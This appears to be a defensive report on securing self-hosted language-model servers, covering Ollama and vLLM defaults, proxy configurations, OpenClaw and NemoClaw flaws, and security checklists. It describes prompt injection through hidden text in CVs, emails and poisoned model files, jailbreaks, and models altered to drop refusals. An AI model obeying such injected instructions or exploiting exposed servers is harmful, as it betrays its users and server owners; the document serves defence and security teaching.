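# Reference deployment code, security checklists and add-on filters for language models: how they work and how much abuse they prevent

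## How language models are deployed insecurely, and three remedies

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Most people use one through a company's website or app, and the model runs on that company's machines. Some makers also publish the weights, the file of numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on a laptop, an office server or a rented machine in a data centre. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and running one yourself is called self-hosting. Companies and hobbyists self-host to save money, keep their data private and control how the model behaves.

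Self-hosting also moves the security work to whoever installs the model. Many self-hosted servers have no password, no monitoring and no checks on the text that goes in or comes out. Three remedies commonly ship with models and the software around them: reference deployments (example code or configuration for others to copy), security checklists, and add-on filters, which are classifiers that flag attacks or harmful text. How much abuse a remedy prevents depends on what it could stop in principle, how many people use it and how well it works in practice.

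### One request through the layers

A deployment has up to four layers. The first is the model's weights. The second is serving software, which loads the weights, does the arithmetic and answers requests over a network. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) splits this layer into inference engines such as vLLM, which do the computing, and serving frameworks such as Ollama, which give other programs a standard way to send requests. The third layer is an application, such as a chat page. The application may connect the model to a fourth layer of tools, which are functions that search the web, open files or run code.

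Suppose an employee of a small firm types "Which March invoices are unpaid?" into the firm's chat page. The application puts the firm's standing instructions before the question and sends the whole text to the serving software, at a network address and a port (a number that identifies a program on a machine). The serving software runs the text through the model's weights and returns the output. If the output is a call to a tool, such as one that opens the invoice folder, the application runs the tool, adds the invoices to the text and sends it all back to the serving software. This repeats until the model outputs an answer, which the chat page displays.

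The serving software will answer any program that can reach its port, not just the firm's chat page. Besides chat, Ollama's interface has commands to list the installed models, download new ones, upload them elsewhere, and create, copy or delete them (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026, *OllamaDrama*). The tool step has a different weakness. The invoices reach the model in the same stream of text as the firm's instructions, so a sentence inside an invoice can work as an instruction too.

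### Why the maker's protections stay behind

A company that serves a model from its own machines can still update safety filters, monitor usage, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down after release. None of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could train the company's two open-weight models further to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. It also said that some developers would need extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models.

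Downloaded model weights retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, at least until someone trains it away, but they don't include account bans, usage monitoring or filters. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers on the public internet, calls the result a "governance inversion", in which a few labs supply the models while accountability is spread across thousands of home networks and server closets.

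Protection then depends on the operator. A careless operator may well keep safe settings or a filter if they come ready-made, but one who wants harmful output can delete the filter. For this reason, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) rules out input and output controls as a way to constrain malicious users who run the weights themselves.

### How a private server becomes public

A program that accepts network connections binds to an address, which determines where those connections can come from. Binding to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, "restricts incoming connections to the local machine only", according to *Security Considerations* in the documentation for OpenVINO, a toolkit that runs models. A program that binds to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through every network interface the machine has.

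Ollama uses loopback binding on port 11434 as its default setting, according to Ollama's *FAQ*, and one variable changes it:

```
OLLAMA_HOST=127.0.0.1:11434    # default: this machine only
OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0:11434      # every network the machine is on
```

Someone might make this change on a home desktop to use the model from a laptop. Behind a typical home router, other devices in the house can then connect, but strangers still cannot. On a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, the same line opens the server to the whole internet. The local interface requires no authentication, according to Ollama's *Authentication* page, and changing the address does not add any.

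Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as publicly accessible by default, but according to Ollama's documentation and SentinelLABS, it accepts connections only from the same machine (loopback) unless someone changes the setting. The documentation is the better authority on this point. Hou and colleagues are right that Ollama requires no password by default.

Authentication means that a server requires proof of identity, usually a password or a secret string called an API key, before it acts on a request. Some servers require it for only some requests. vLLM, for example, offers an API key, but its *Security* page warns operators not to rely on it exclusively. The key protects the main addresses for text generation, and other addresses on the same server work without it. One of them offers the same text generation, and others can pause the server or update the model's weights.

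A reverse proxy, a separate program in front of the model server, can close such gaps. It receives requests from the network and passes on those its rules allow, so the model server can keep its loopback binding. vLLM recommends a proxy that forwards requests only to a short list of permitted addresses and adds its own authentication, rate limits and logs. OpenVINO also recommends a proxy, because its model server has neither access restrictions nor encryption.

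However, a proxy blocks only the requests its rules exclude. Ollama publishes a sample configuration for Nginx, a widely used proxy program, that forwards every request to Ollama without requiring a password. An operator who copies it unchanged onto a machine with a public address exposes the server without authentication, even though Ollama itself still listens only on the loopback address.

### Kinds of abuse

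The simplest abuse is to use someone else's model for free. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* calls this LLMjacking and describes attackers who resell the stolen access at a discount through criminal marketplaces. The owner pays for the electricity and hardware while the attacker gets the text. SentinelLABS considers this arrangement well suited to bulk work such as spam and phishing. If the server forwards requests to a paid cloud model, the owner may have to pay for those too.

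Attackers can use the management commands to steal or delete models. Hou and colleagues point out that a single request can delete a model on an Ollama server without authentication. If the deleted model came from a public library, its owner can download it again. If the firm trained the model on its own data, a thief who copies it may also obtain confidential information.

In a host takeover, the attacker gains control of the machine itself, often through a flaw in the serving software, and can then read stored passwords or mine cryptocurrency. Everything else on the machine is also at risk, including data unrelated to the model.

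An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to the server by hiding instructions in content that the model will later read. In an example from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, so developers may never eliminate the problem. He advises them to limit what a fooled model can access. The potential damage depends on the model's tools. A model that only writes summaries can produce a false summary, but vLLM warns that its optional code-running tool executes code that prompt injection may have influenced, in a container that may be able to reach the internal network.

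The last kind is harmful output on request, such as a phishing email or instructions for a weapon. If the model refuses, the user may try a jailbreak, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as prompts "designed to bypass safeguards and make an AI system produce harmful content". The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. A jailbreak may be unnecessary with a self-hosted model. People circulate "abliterated" versions, with weights altered so that the model no longer refuses, and SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers whose standing instructions explicitly removed the safety guardrails.

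Elzer and colleagues observed these categories in practice when they ran four honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do, for 84 days in 2026. Most of the traffic only identified the server and its models, but they also recorded attempts to consume computing resources, tamper with models, take over the host, inject prompts and obtain harmful text.

### What each remedy could stop

A reference deployment is example code or configuration that a model or software maker publishes for others to copy when they run a model. It works largely through default settings, which apply unless the person installing the program changes them. A good one might keep the model server reachable only from its own machine (the loopback binding), put an authenticated proxy in front of it, and leave risky tools off.

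A security checklist is a published list of settings and practices to verify before or during deployment. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community of security practitioners, publishes a prominent current example, the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks and gives guidance on reducing them. Prompt injection ranks first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the list also includes unbounded consumption, the category closest to stolen computing time.

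An add-on filter is a classifier that checks a language model's inputs, outputs or tool results, and it is separate from the model's own safety training. A classifier that is also a language model is called a guard model.

Suppose all three worked perfectly. Operators copy a well-designed reference deployment without weakening it, they carry out every item on a thorough checklist, and the filter never makes a mistake. Large gaps would remain:

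| Kind of abuse | Reference deployment | Security checklist | Add-on filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing time | Stops strangers | Stops strangers | Misses harmless-looking requests |
| Theft or deletion of models | Stops strangers | Stops strangers | No effect on management commands |
| Takeover of the host | Stops most routes; software flaws remain | Stops most routes, and prompts updates | Stops only attacks that pass through the model's text |
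| Prompt injection | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Stops it |
| Harmful output for a stranger or user | Stops strangers, but not authorised users | Same, unless it calls for a filter | Stops it |
| Harmful output for the operator | None | None | None, since the operator can remove it |

The filter is weak in the first row because a thief who asks for a translation sends the same text as a paying customer. Checklists have the broadest reach in theory, but they only help when someone acts on them. The benefits of the remedies also overlap, so they can't simply be added together. For example, a password check prevents the same theft whether the operator copied it from example code or added it after reading a checklist.

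### Measuring a filter

A hypothetical server receives 10,000 requests in a week, of which 100 are attacks and 9,900 are harmless. Its filter flags 90 of the attacks and 99 of the harmless requests. Recall, the share of attacks that the filter flags, is 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is 99/9,900, or 1%. More than half of the filter's 189 alarms are false because harmless requests so heavily outnumber attacks.

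The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. If the filter catches 90 of 100 attacks and the model refuses four of the ten that get through, six succeed and the rate is 6%. If the model would have refused 40 of the 100 without the filter, the rate would have been 60%, so the filter cut successful attacks by 90%, the same figure as its recall. The two figures match only if the filter catches the same share of the attacks the model would refuse as of the attacks that would succeed. If the 90 it caught had included all 40 that the model would have refused anyway, ten attacks would have succeeded instead of six, with recall still at 90%.

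An attacker who makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 6% chance of success, has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰). Many attackers can therefore succeed even when few attempts do, unless something stops them from trying again.

### Counting prevented abuse

Even an accurate filter does nothing on a server that lacks it. A simple product puts the pieces together:

*abuse prevented = share of abuse the remedy addresses × adoption × effectiveness where installed*

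Adoption is the share of deployments in which a remedy is installed and left on. If a filter addresses 40% of all abuse, runs on 25% of deployments and stops 90% of the abuse it addresses there, it prevents 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 9% of all abuse. Stopping 100% of the abuse it addresses would raise that figure to 10%, while doubling adoption would raise it to 18%.

The formula helps organise evidence, but nobody has confirmed it empirically, and its factors are not independent. Careful operators are probably the most likely to install a filter, and their servers may attract less abuse anyway. If the 25% of deployments with the filter would have suffered only 5% of the abuse it addresses, the product falls from 9% to 1.8%. An attacker blocked by one server may also move to another, which leaves the first owner safer but the total amount of abuse almost unchanged. Counting incidents also gives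 a few stolen minutes of computing the same weight as the takeover of a company's server.

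## What reference code and default settings do

Every new installation uses the default settings until someone changes them. The safety of an ordinary self-hosted server therefore depends heavily on which defaults the toolmakers chose and whether their example code overrides them.

Five projects show the range of deployment code. Ollama and vLLM serve models. Open WebUI is a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. OpenClaw is an agent, a program that lets a model act through tools. Its owner sends it messages over WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar service, and it can run commands on the owner's computer. Llama Stack began as Meta's reference server for applications built on its Llama models.

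### The defaults compared

The documentation is most complete for Ollama, vLLM and OpenClaw:

| Default | Ollama | vLLM | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network binding | Loopback; all interfaces in Docker | All interfaces | Loopback; wider in container images |
| Authentication | None | Optional API key, off | Owner must approve unknown senders on most channels |
| Encryption | None | Off until the operator supplies a certificate | Left to a proxy or private network |
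| Privileges | A separate account on Linux; root in Docker | Those of the account that starts it | Runs commands on the host without asking |
| Add-on filter | None | None | None, though it marks outside text as untrusted |

vLLM has the most open network default of the three. vLLM's command reference gives port 8000 and no host name, and when the host name is blank the server accepts connections through every interface. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the same blank default for the version that Red Hat supports. vLLM may also open internal channels, through which its own processes coordinate, and these too listen on every interface by default. vLLM inherits this from PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath it, whose developers regard it as intended behaviour. The recommended remedy is a firewall that blocks everything except the port for ordinary requests.

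Operators who set vLLM's API key exactly as instructed could still have had no working authentication. From version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, a flaw in how vLLM's web components trusted one another let people use the interface without the key, according to *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

Llama Stack started with no authentication of its own. The proposal *feat(auth, rfc): Add support for Bearer (api_key) Authentication* added an optional setting that names an outside service to check each caller's key. The reasoning was that any real deployment would already have a login system, so Llama Stack only needed a way to consult it. Meta's filters come in a separate framework, LlamaFirewall. *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a scanner for attack phrases, a monitor that looks for an agent straying from its user's goal, and a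 checker for insecure code. A developer has to connect these to the application.

Open WebUI has user accounts and a login page. The start command in *Open WebUI Docker*, a community guide, makes the page available on port 3000 to every network the machine is connected to. The connection is unencrypted unless the operator adds a proxy, so on a public address the login protects the models, but users send their passwords over the internet as readable text.

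### Why accounts of Ollama's default conflict

Ollama still bound to loopback by default at the end of November 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), a German security guide. Some advice gets this wrong, including *Running Ollama locally*, a post on the developer site Hashnode, which says the program binds to 0.0.0.0 unless someone changes it.

The mistake is understandable, because several common ways of installing Ollama override the default. One is Docker, which runs a program in a container, an isolated environment with its own private network. Loopback inside a container means the container alone, so a program that listened only there would be unreachable even from the machine hosting it. Ollama's container listens on every interface for this reason, as a log line in a Docker tutorial from the hosting company centron shows. A separate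 Docker option then determines who can reach the container:

```
-p 11434:11434              # every network the host is on
-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434    # the host machine only
```

Ollama's own Docker example uses the first form. A firewall may not protect an operator who copies it, because, according to KIberblick, Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. The operator can block port 11434 in ufw, see the rule in the list, and still have an open server.

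Third-party packages also change the default. Unraid, an operating system for home servers, offers an Ollama template with the address already set to 0.0.0.0:11434. According to a note beside the setting, users should enter 127.0.0.1 for internal access only.

Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, acknowledge the loopback default but argue that Ollama's documented setup for several users makes network-wide exposure "the recommended deployment posture". This is slightly overstated, since the FAQ explains how to open the server but doesn't advise everyone to do so. Their underlying complaint is fair, however, because Ollama's general example of how to set a variable on macOS and Linux is `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0:11434`, with no warning beside it that the interface lacks a password.

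So Ollama is private when someone installs it directly on a computer and open to the surrounding network when someone follows its Docker example.

### The dispute over a built-in password

*12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, by LeakIX, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, describes how users have asked Ollama for built-in authentication since October 2023. The first person to ask was told to use Nginx. A second request in November drew more than 25 comments before it was closed. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a password check, but Ollama's founder, Jeffrey Morgan, declined it and suggested using a proxy "for the time being". That December he explained more fully that operators have different authentication arrangements, so Ollama would concentrate on answering requests and leave logins to the proxy in front of it. More proposals in early 2025 stalled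 or were declined for the same reason.

This argument has some merit, because a company usually wants staff to log in through the system it already has, and a second login inside the model server is more code that can fail. A built-in check can also give a false sense of security. vLLM's API key, for example, covers only some addresses, and callers could bypass it in many versions.

LeakIX accepts that proxies work but objects that "nobody does it", citing a count of more than 12,000 exposed servers without authentication. The count shows that thousands of operators haven't followed the maintainers' advice, but it can't establish what share of operators use a proxy, because the scan looked for unprotected servers. LeakIX also argues that when a server has no password, any stranger who can reach it can try to exploit any flaw later found in the software. A password doesn't fix the flaw, but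 it greatly reduces the number of people who can exploit it.

Adding an API key option seems to take little work. ShadovvBeast (2023), *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication*, added one to llama.cpp, the open-source engine on which Ollama was built, in December 2023, two months after the first request for the feature in Ollama. But an optional key protects only the people who set one, and someone who opens a server to the network without thinking about passwords will probably not set a key either. A server that refused outside connections until its operator chose a key would help that person more. The database Redis adopted a similar safeguard in 2016, after attackers had compromised thousands of open installations.

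In 2026, Ollama's local interface still requires no authentication. The API keys that Ollama issues are for its hosted service at ollama.com. The package index pkg.go.dev (2026) lists the missing authentication among Ollama's known vulnerabilities, under an entry about strangers managing an owner's models. Development has otherwise continued quickly, and a listing from Aix-Marseille Université dates version 0.40.10 to 23 October 2026.

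### A minimal safe configuration

The configuration below lets a firm's staff chat with a model from their own computers. It starts from Ollama's sample Nginx file and adds encryption, a password and a limit on which commands can pass. The first two lines go in Ollama's service settings and the rest in Nginx.

```
OLLAMA_HOST=127.0.0.1:11434
OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1

server {
    listen 443 ssl;
    server_name models.example.com;
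    ssl_certificate     /etc/nginx/models.crt;
    ssl_certificate_key /etc/nginx/models.key;

    auth_basic           "Restricted Access";
    auth_basic_user_file /etc/nginx/.htpasswd;

    location = /api/chat {
        proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:11434;
        proxy_set_header Host localhost:11434;
    }
    location / { return 403; }
}
```

`OLLAMA_HOST=127.0.0.1:11434` prevents other machines from reaching Ollama except through the proxy. This is already the default, but setting it explicitly makes the choice visible to the next administrator. When Ollama listens only on a loopback address, it also checks the host name on each request and rejects unfamiliar ones, which stops many attempts by web pages to reach the server through a browser on the same machine. Ollama skips this check when it listens more widely, as it does inside a Docker container, so a Docker installation lacks the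 check even if the operator publishes the port only to the host machine.

Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` turns off Ollama's cloud models, which run on the company's own computers. Without this setting, an intruder could use those models through the owner's Ollama account if the server is signed in to it.

`listen 443 ssl` accepts encrypted connections, and the two certificate lines supply the files that encryption needs. These lines prevent anyone on the network path from reading the prompts, the answers or the password. Ollama's sample listens on port 80 without encryption. `server_name` is the address staff type and prevents nothing by itself.

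The two `auth_basic` lines stop strangers from using the computing time by making Nginx ask for a name and password and compare them with a stored list. ThingsBoard's *Local AI with Ollama* uses the same two lines in its example for connecting an industrial monitoring platform to a model.

`location = /api/chat` matches only the address for conversations. `proxy_pass` forwards those requests to Ollama, and the `Host` line labels them with the local name that Ollama accepts. `location /` refuses requests to every other address. Someone who steals an employee's password can therefore run up the electricity bill but can't delete, replace or copy the firm's models through the proxy. Administrators run those commands on the machine itself.

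Nginx also logs who connected and when, which is useful because Ollama does not log requests by default. The standard Nginx log omits the prompts, so an operator can spot a stolen account making thousands of requests but can't see what the thief asked for.

Bertram (2026), in *Run Ollama on Windows Server Without Exposing Your LLMs*, builds much the same setup with Microsoft's tools, binding Ollama to the loopback address and using a proxy to add encryption and a login.

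The configuration does not limit how many requests a user can send. It also does not examine the text of the requests, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can still mislead the model. It does not update anything either, and KIberblick points to a flaw in Ollama versions before 0.17.1 that exposes the contents of the server's memory to strangers. The guide also advises allowing outgoing connections only to the model libraries the firm uses, so that an intruder cannot make the server download a model from elsewhere.

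Operators can check whether their server is open to the internet by requesting Ollama's model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. If they get a list back, even an empty one, the server is open. Getting no reply suggests the server is closed but doesn't prove it, because the server may still be reachable through another port, a tunnel or an IPv6 address (the newer kind of internet address, which people often forget to check).

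### OpenClaw's defaults and its audit command

OpenClaw's developers write on its security page that it "ships with conservative defaults". On a regular installation, its central program, the Gateway, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on (loopback binding). On most chat services, a stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code, and OpenClaw ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. The developers describe container images as a deliberate exception. These accept connections from outside the container, for the same practical reason as Ollama's container images, and the developers tell operators to add authentication.

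These defaults restrict who can reach the agent but place far fewer limits on what it can do. OpenClaw runs commands on its host without asking for approval, and a sandbox (which limits the files and networks a program can access) is optional. OpenClaw's detailed security guide calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because OpenClaw is designed for one trusted user per installation.

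A trusted owner can still ask the agent to read an untrusted email. The guide acknowledges that this allows prompt injection even when nobody else can message the agent, and that written instructions to the model do not solve the problem. OpenClaw puts boundary markers around outside text and removes certain character sequences that some models would treat as the start of a new speaker's turn. The developers recommend sandboxes, approval prompts and fewer tools for firmer protection, but much of that is off by default. "Conservative" therefore describes the network settings on a regular installation accurately, but not the agent's powers.

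The guide includes a stricter configuration that owners can copy. It keeps the Gateway on loopback, requires a long random token, gives each sender a separate conversation, and blocks the tools that run programs or read and write files. Adopting all of it removes much of what makes the agent useful, and the developers suggest restoring tools selectively for agents the owner trusts.

The owner of an installation can run `openclaw security audit` to check how far its configuration has moved from the recommended settings. The command reports each problem with an identifier, such as `gateway.bind_no_auth` for a Gateway that is open to the network without authentication. Some checks look for dangerous combinations. For example, a chat group that anyone can join may be harmless until the agent in it can run commands. Other checks catch settings that have no effect, such as sandbox rules when the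 sandbox is off.

The `--deep` option also tries to contact the running Gateway, which can reveal whether the live program differs from its written settings. The `--fix` option limits open groups to approved members, turns the redaction of sensitive details in logs back on, and tightens the permissions on OpenClaw's files. It does not close a public Gateway, add a missing password or turn on the sandbox, even though the developers tell owners to fix public exposure immediately. Those changes could lock an owner out or break a working setup, which is presumably why the developers left them to a person.

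An audit command improves on a written list by checking the settings automatically. But someone has to run it, and it doesn't test whether the model would obey a malicious email. It can also warn about OpenClaw's own default of allowing unrestricted commands. The developers describe this as a broad warning, not proof of a bug. Owners who see it on a normal installation may learn to skim the other warnings.

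### When the example itself is wrong

Reference code can spread mistakes as easily as good settings. NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a reference stack for running agents such as OpenClaw inside sandboxes, so the people who choose it are often trying to be careful. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) found that NemoClaw weakened the security of Ollama, the model server it relied on. The sandbox could not reach Ollama on the loopback address, so NemoClaw started Ollama on every network interface. This fixed the connection but also switched off Ollama's host-name check. The installer still told users that Ollama was "on localhost", which would lead most people to think it was private.

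As a result, a malicious web page could take control of Ollama if the user merely visited it. In a demonstration, Itach and Luz planted an instruction in the model's files that affected every later conversation, including those in which the agent sent its own standing instructions. The sandbox still limited what the agent could do to the computer, but it did not protect the company accounts and code repositories that an agent may have permission to use.

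Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). Luz told the outlet that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux. When Ollama runs on the Windows side of a Windows machine, it still listens on every interface without authentication, and users get only a warning.

The corrected design in NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* resembles the safe configuration above. Ollama stays on loopback, and a proxy on another port requires a random token that NemoClaw generates at installation. If Ollama is already listening more widely, the setup program restarts it on loopback. The command that lists installed models still works without the token so that automatic health checks keep working, which means anyone who can reach the proxy can see which models the owner has.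 Documentation for an earlier release, version 0.0.31, already described a loopback binding and proxy, so someone who relied on it could have believed the problem was solved before the fix that Luz describes.

NVIDIA can fix NemoClaw for people who install the new version, but code that developers have pasted into their own projects doesn't get updated this way. The security company Oligo documented this problem in its 2025 report on "ShadowMQ", a family of flaws in software that serves models. Llama Stack had handled internal messages in a way that could let a sender run code on the server. Meta fixed the flaw in 2024, but Oligo then found the same unsafe pattern in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and other projects, each of which needed its own fix. In one of them, SGLang, the vulnerable file included a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

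A similar case involved the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic published small reference servers to show developers how to build their own. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that the example for SQLite, a common database, let untrusted text alter database commands. By then, developers had forked (copied) the code more than 5,000 times. Many forks never run anywhere, so that number is a poor estimate of how many systems were at risk. Anthropic had already archived the example and did not plan to fix it, so anyone using a copy had to find and repair the flaw themselves.

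## What security checklists ask for

Someone who copied Anthropic's SQLite example can repair it only if they know that copied code needs checking. Security checklists are meant to supply that knowledge in advance. Because each checklist has to serve thousands of organisations, a typical item sets a goal, such as controlling who can reach the model, and leaves the operator to find the setting that achieves it.

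### The main lists

The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with six other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It is for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own machines or in a private cloud. According to NSA (2024), it is most useful in "high-threat, high-value environments", and NSA's announcement names owners of national security systems and defence companies as its readers. Recommendations such as keeping model weights in specially protected storage and requiring two people to authorise access make sense for a defence contractor's private model, but not for a small firm that downloaded a free one.

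The OWASP Top 10 ranks risks, so a developer can use it to set priorities but can't pass or fail it. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 and reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Model theft lost its own category in 2025, but unbounded consumption still covers attackers who clone a model by sending it many queries. A stranger on an open Ollama server can steal the model more easily by using the management commands to upload it.

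OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is closer to an ordinary checklist. It contains 191 numbered requirements at three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 suits systems that serve customers or handle personal data, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production. The standard was once much longer, with more than 400 requirements advertised in OWASP's listing for a conference talk in June 2026. Even the shorter version is a lot of work for a small firm. At 15 minutes each, all 191 checks would take about 48 hours, although a firm that trains no models can skip the chapter on training data.

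Governments and standards bodies have produced other lists. Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI based a standard on it. Cyber Compliance Watch, an index of security publications, lists the standard's current version as ETSI EN 304 223. In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed "control overlays" for AI, each of which selects items from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and adapts them to one kind of system.

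| List | Date or version | Length | Intended readers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint government guidance | April 2024 | About 40 practices | Organisations running outside developers' AI, especially in defence | Advice |
| OWASP Top 10 | August 2026 | 10 risks | Developers, architects and security teams | Voluntary |
| OWASP AISVS | Version 1.0 | 191 requirements | Developers, security engineers and auditors | Voluntary |
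| UK code of practice | January 2025 | 13 principles | Developers and operators of AI | Voluntary |
| NIST control overlays | Proposed August 2025 | One overlay per kind of system | Organisations that use NIST's catalogue | The catalogue binds US federal agencies, not private firms in general |

A contract can make a voluntary checklist binding. OWASP suggests that buyers cite particular AISVS requirements when assessing suppliers, and the joint guidance advises organisations to consider security requirements when drawing up contracts for AI products. Neither practice applies to someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home.

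### What the items cover

The joint guidance and OWASP's AISVS cover many of the same topics, but AISVS goes further on agents and tools. *付録 D*, an appendix in a pre-release Japanese edition of AISVS, sorts the standard's controls by type. Some of those controls may have changed before version 1.0.

For networks, the agencies recommend firewalls that admit only listed addresses, and sandboxes around the software that runs models. OWASP's appendix also recommends blocking everything the operator has not explicitly allowed, including outgoing connections. It includes a check on the host name of each request, the protection that NVIDIA's NemoClaw accidentally switched off in Ollama. However, OWASP lists that check under Model Context Protocol servers, so an operator who runs only Ollama could easily miss it.

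The agencies ask for logins that resist phishing and separate rights for users and administrators. OWASP adds that an agent should have its own credentials rather than use those of the employee it acts for, because otherwise an agent that is tricked can do anything the employee can. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a tool that only needs to read a database but logs in with an account that can also change and delete records.

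The software supply chain includes the model files as well as the programs that run them. The agencies tell operators to confirm where each file came from, check that nobody has altered it, and inspect downloaded models in a separate environment before using them. OWASP's appendix also covers the surrounding code. It warns against the `:latest` label, which tells Docker to fetch the newest version, because the contents can change without the operator noticing. Another control is to check for unmaintained components. That check might catch an archived example installed as a package, but it could miss the same code pasted into the project's own files.

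The joint guidance has little on model input and output. One item recommends validating and cleaning all input, with prompt injection as an example, and none covers the tools a model can call. AISVS has chapters on agents and the Model Context Protocol. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the standard requires operators to screen tool results for hidden instructions before the model reads them, so an operator who follows it would probably install an add-on filter. But OWASP does not treat filtering as sufficient. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 Top 10 advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

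Monitoring mostly means logging. The agencies want logs of inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts, and they suggest watching for frequent or repetitive requests. Logging inputs and outputs takes extra work with Ollama, because its default log leaves out the text of prompts and replies. Keeping that text also creates a new store of confidential data, and OWASP lists logging prompts without removing personal data as a common mistake.

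For incident response, the joint guidance recommends a way to block a suspected user immediately or cut all incoming connections to the model. It also recommends backups that nobody can alter and an automated way to return to an earlier version. OWASP's appendix extends the shutdown to the agent's tools, credentials and stored memory. If only the model is stopped, an attacker could still have a working password that the agent had used.

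### How precise the items are

Some checklist items are too vague for readers to tell whether they have met them. One practice in the joint guidance is to "promote a collaborative culture for all parties involved". This may be good advice, but two honest managers could disagree about whether the same office follows it. Other items depend on one undefined word. *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, an industry guide, rules out access to a model's interface without authentication or monitoring "unless absolutely necessary". Because the guide doesn't define "necessary", a developer could in good faith apply the exception just because passwords are inconvenient.

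OWASP tried to avoid this problem in AISVS. Every requirement begins with "Verify that", and OWASP excluded anything an auditor could not check objectively, according to the preface to the Japanese edition (*序文*). One requirement in version 1.0 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can check this by comparing the schedule with the dates on the credentials. But the requirement sets no maximum interval, so even a schedule of once every ten years would satisfy its wording.

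AISVS also names no products, and the joint guidance mentions no model-serving program. An operator told to set a network policy that blocks connections by default still has to work out that, for Ollama in Docker, this means adding `127.0.0.1:` to the port setting. OWASP's online research wiki helps by suggesting audit steps and tools for each AISVS requirement.

AISVS deliberately leaves out general application security as well. OWASP covers topics such as login sessions and malicious database commands in an older standard for web applications, and tells organisations to use the two together. A firm that checks its system against only the AI standard could therefore miss an ordinary security flaw in its chat page.

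### Ten items on one exposed server

Some authors state which threats each item reduces, but they can overstate the benefit. RAND, an American research organisation, says that reporting channels and rewards for people who find jailbreaks reduce prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and several other threats. A reward may help a developer discover a weakness, but the attack still works until somebody fixes it. Applying the items to a particular server shows more clearly which threats they reduce.

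Suppose a wholesaler with 12 employees rents a cloud machine and starts Ollama with the Docker command that opens port 11434 to every network. Anyone on the internet can use the server without a password. The same machine runs an agent that reads the firm's shared inbox, looks up orders in a database and sends replies. Only staff can open the agent's page, but the agent's database account can change and delete records.

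A stranger who finds the port can use the firm's computing time, copy or delete its models, or exploit a known flaw in Ollama. They can also influence what the agent does by replacing the model with a version that contains a planted instruction, as Itach and Luz demonstrated. Someone who never finds the port can still email hidden instructions to the shared inbox.

The first seven items below come from the joint guidance and the last three from OWASP:

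| Item | Effect on this server |
|---|---|
| 1. A firewall that admits only listed addresses | Keeps strangers away from the port |
| 2. Authentication on the model's interface | Keeps out the same strangers, even if the firewall fails |
| 3. Encrypted connections | Stops eavesdropping, but strangers can still connect |
| 4. Software updates | Stop attacks through flaws that the developers have fixed |
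| 5. Encryption of stored model weights | None against these attacks |
| 6. Checks on input for prompt injection | Stop some malicious emails |
| 7. Logs with automatic alerts | Stop nothing alone, but can reveal an attack sooner |
| 8. A limit on requests from each source | Slows the theft of computing time |
| 9. Minimum permissions for tools | Stops the agent changing or deleting records |
| 10. Human approval for high-impact actions | Stops a harmful reply if an employee notices it |

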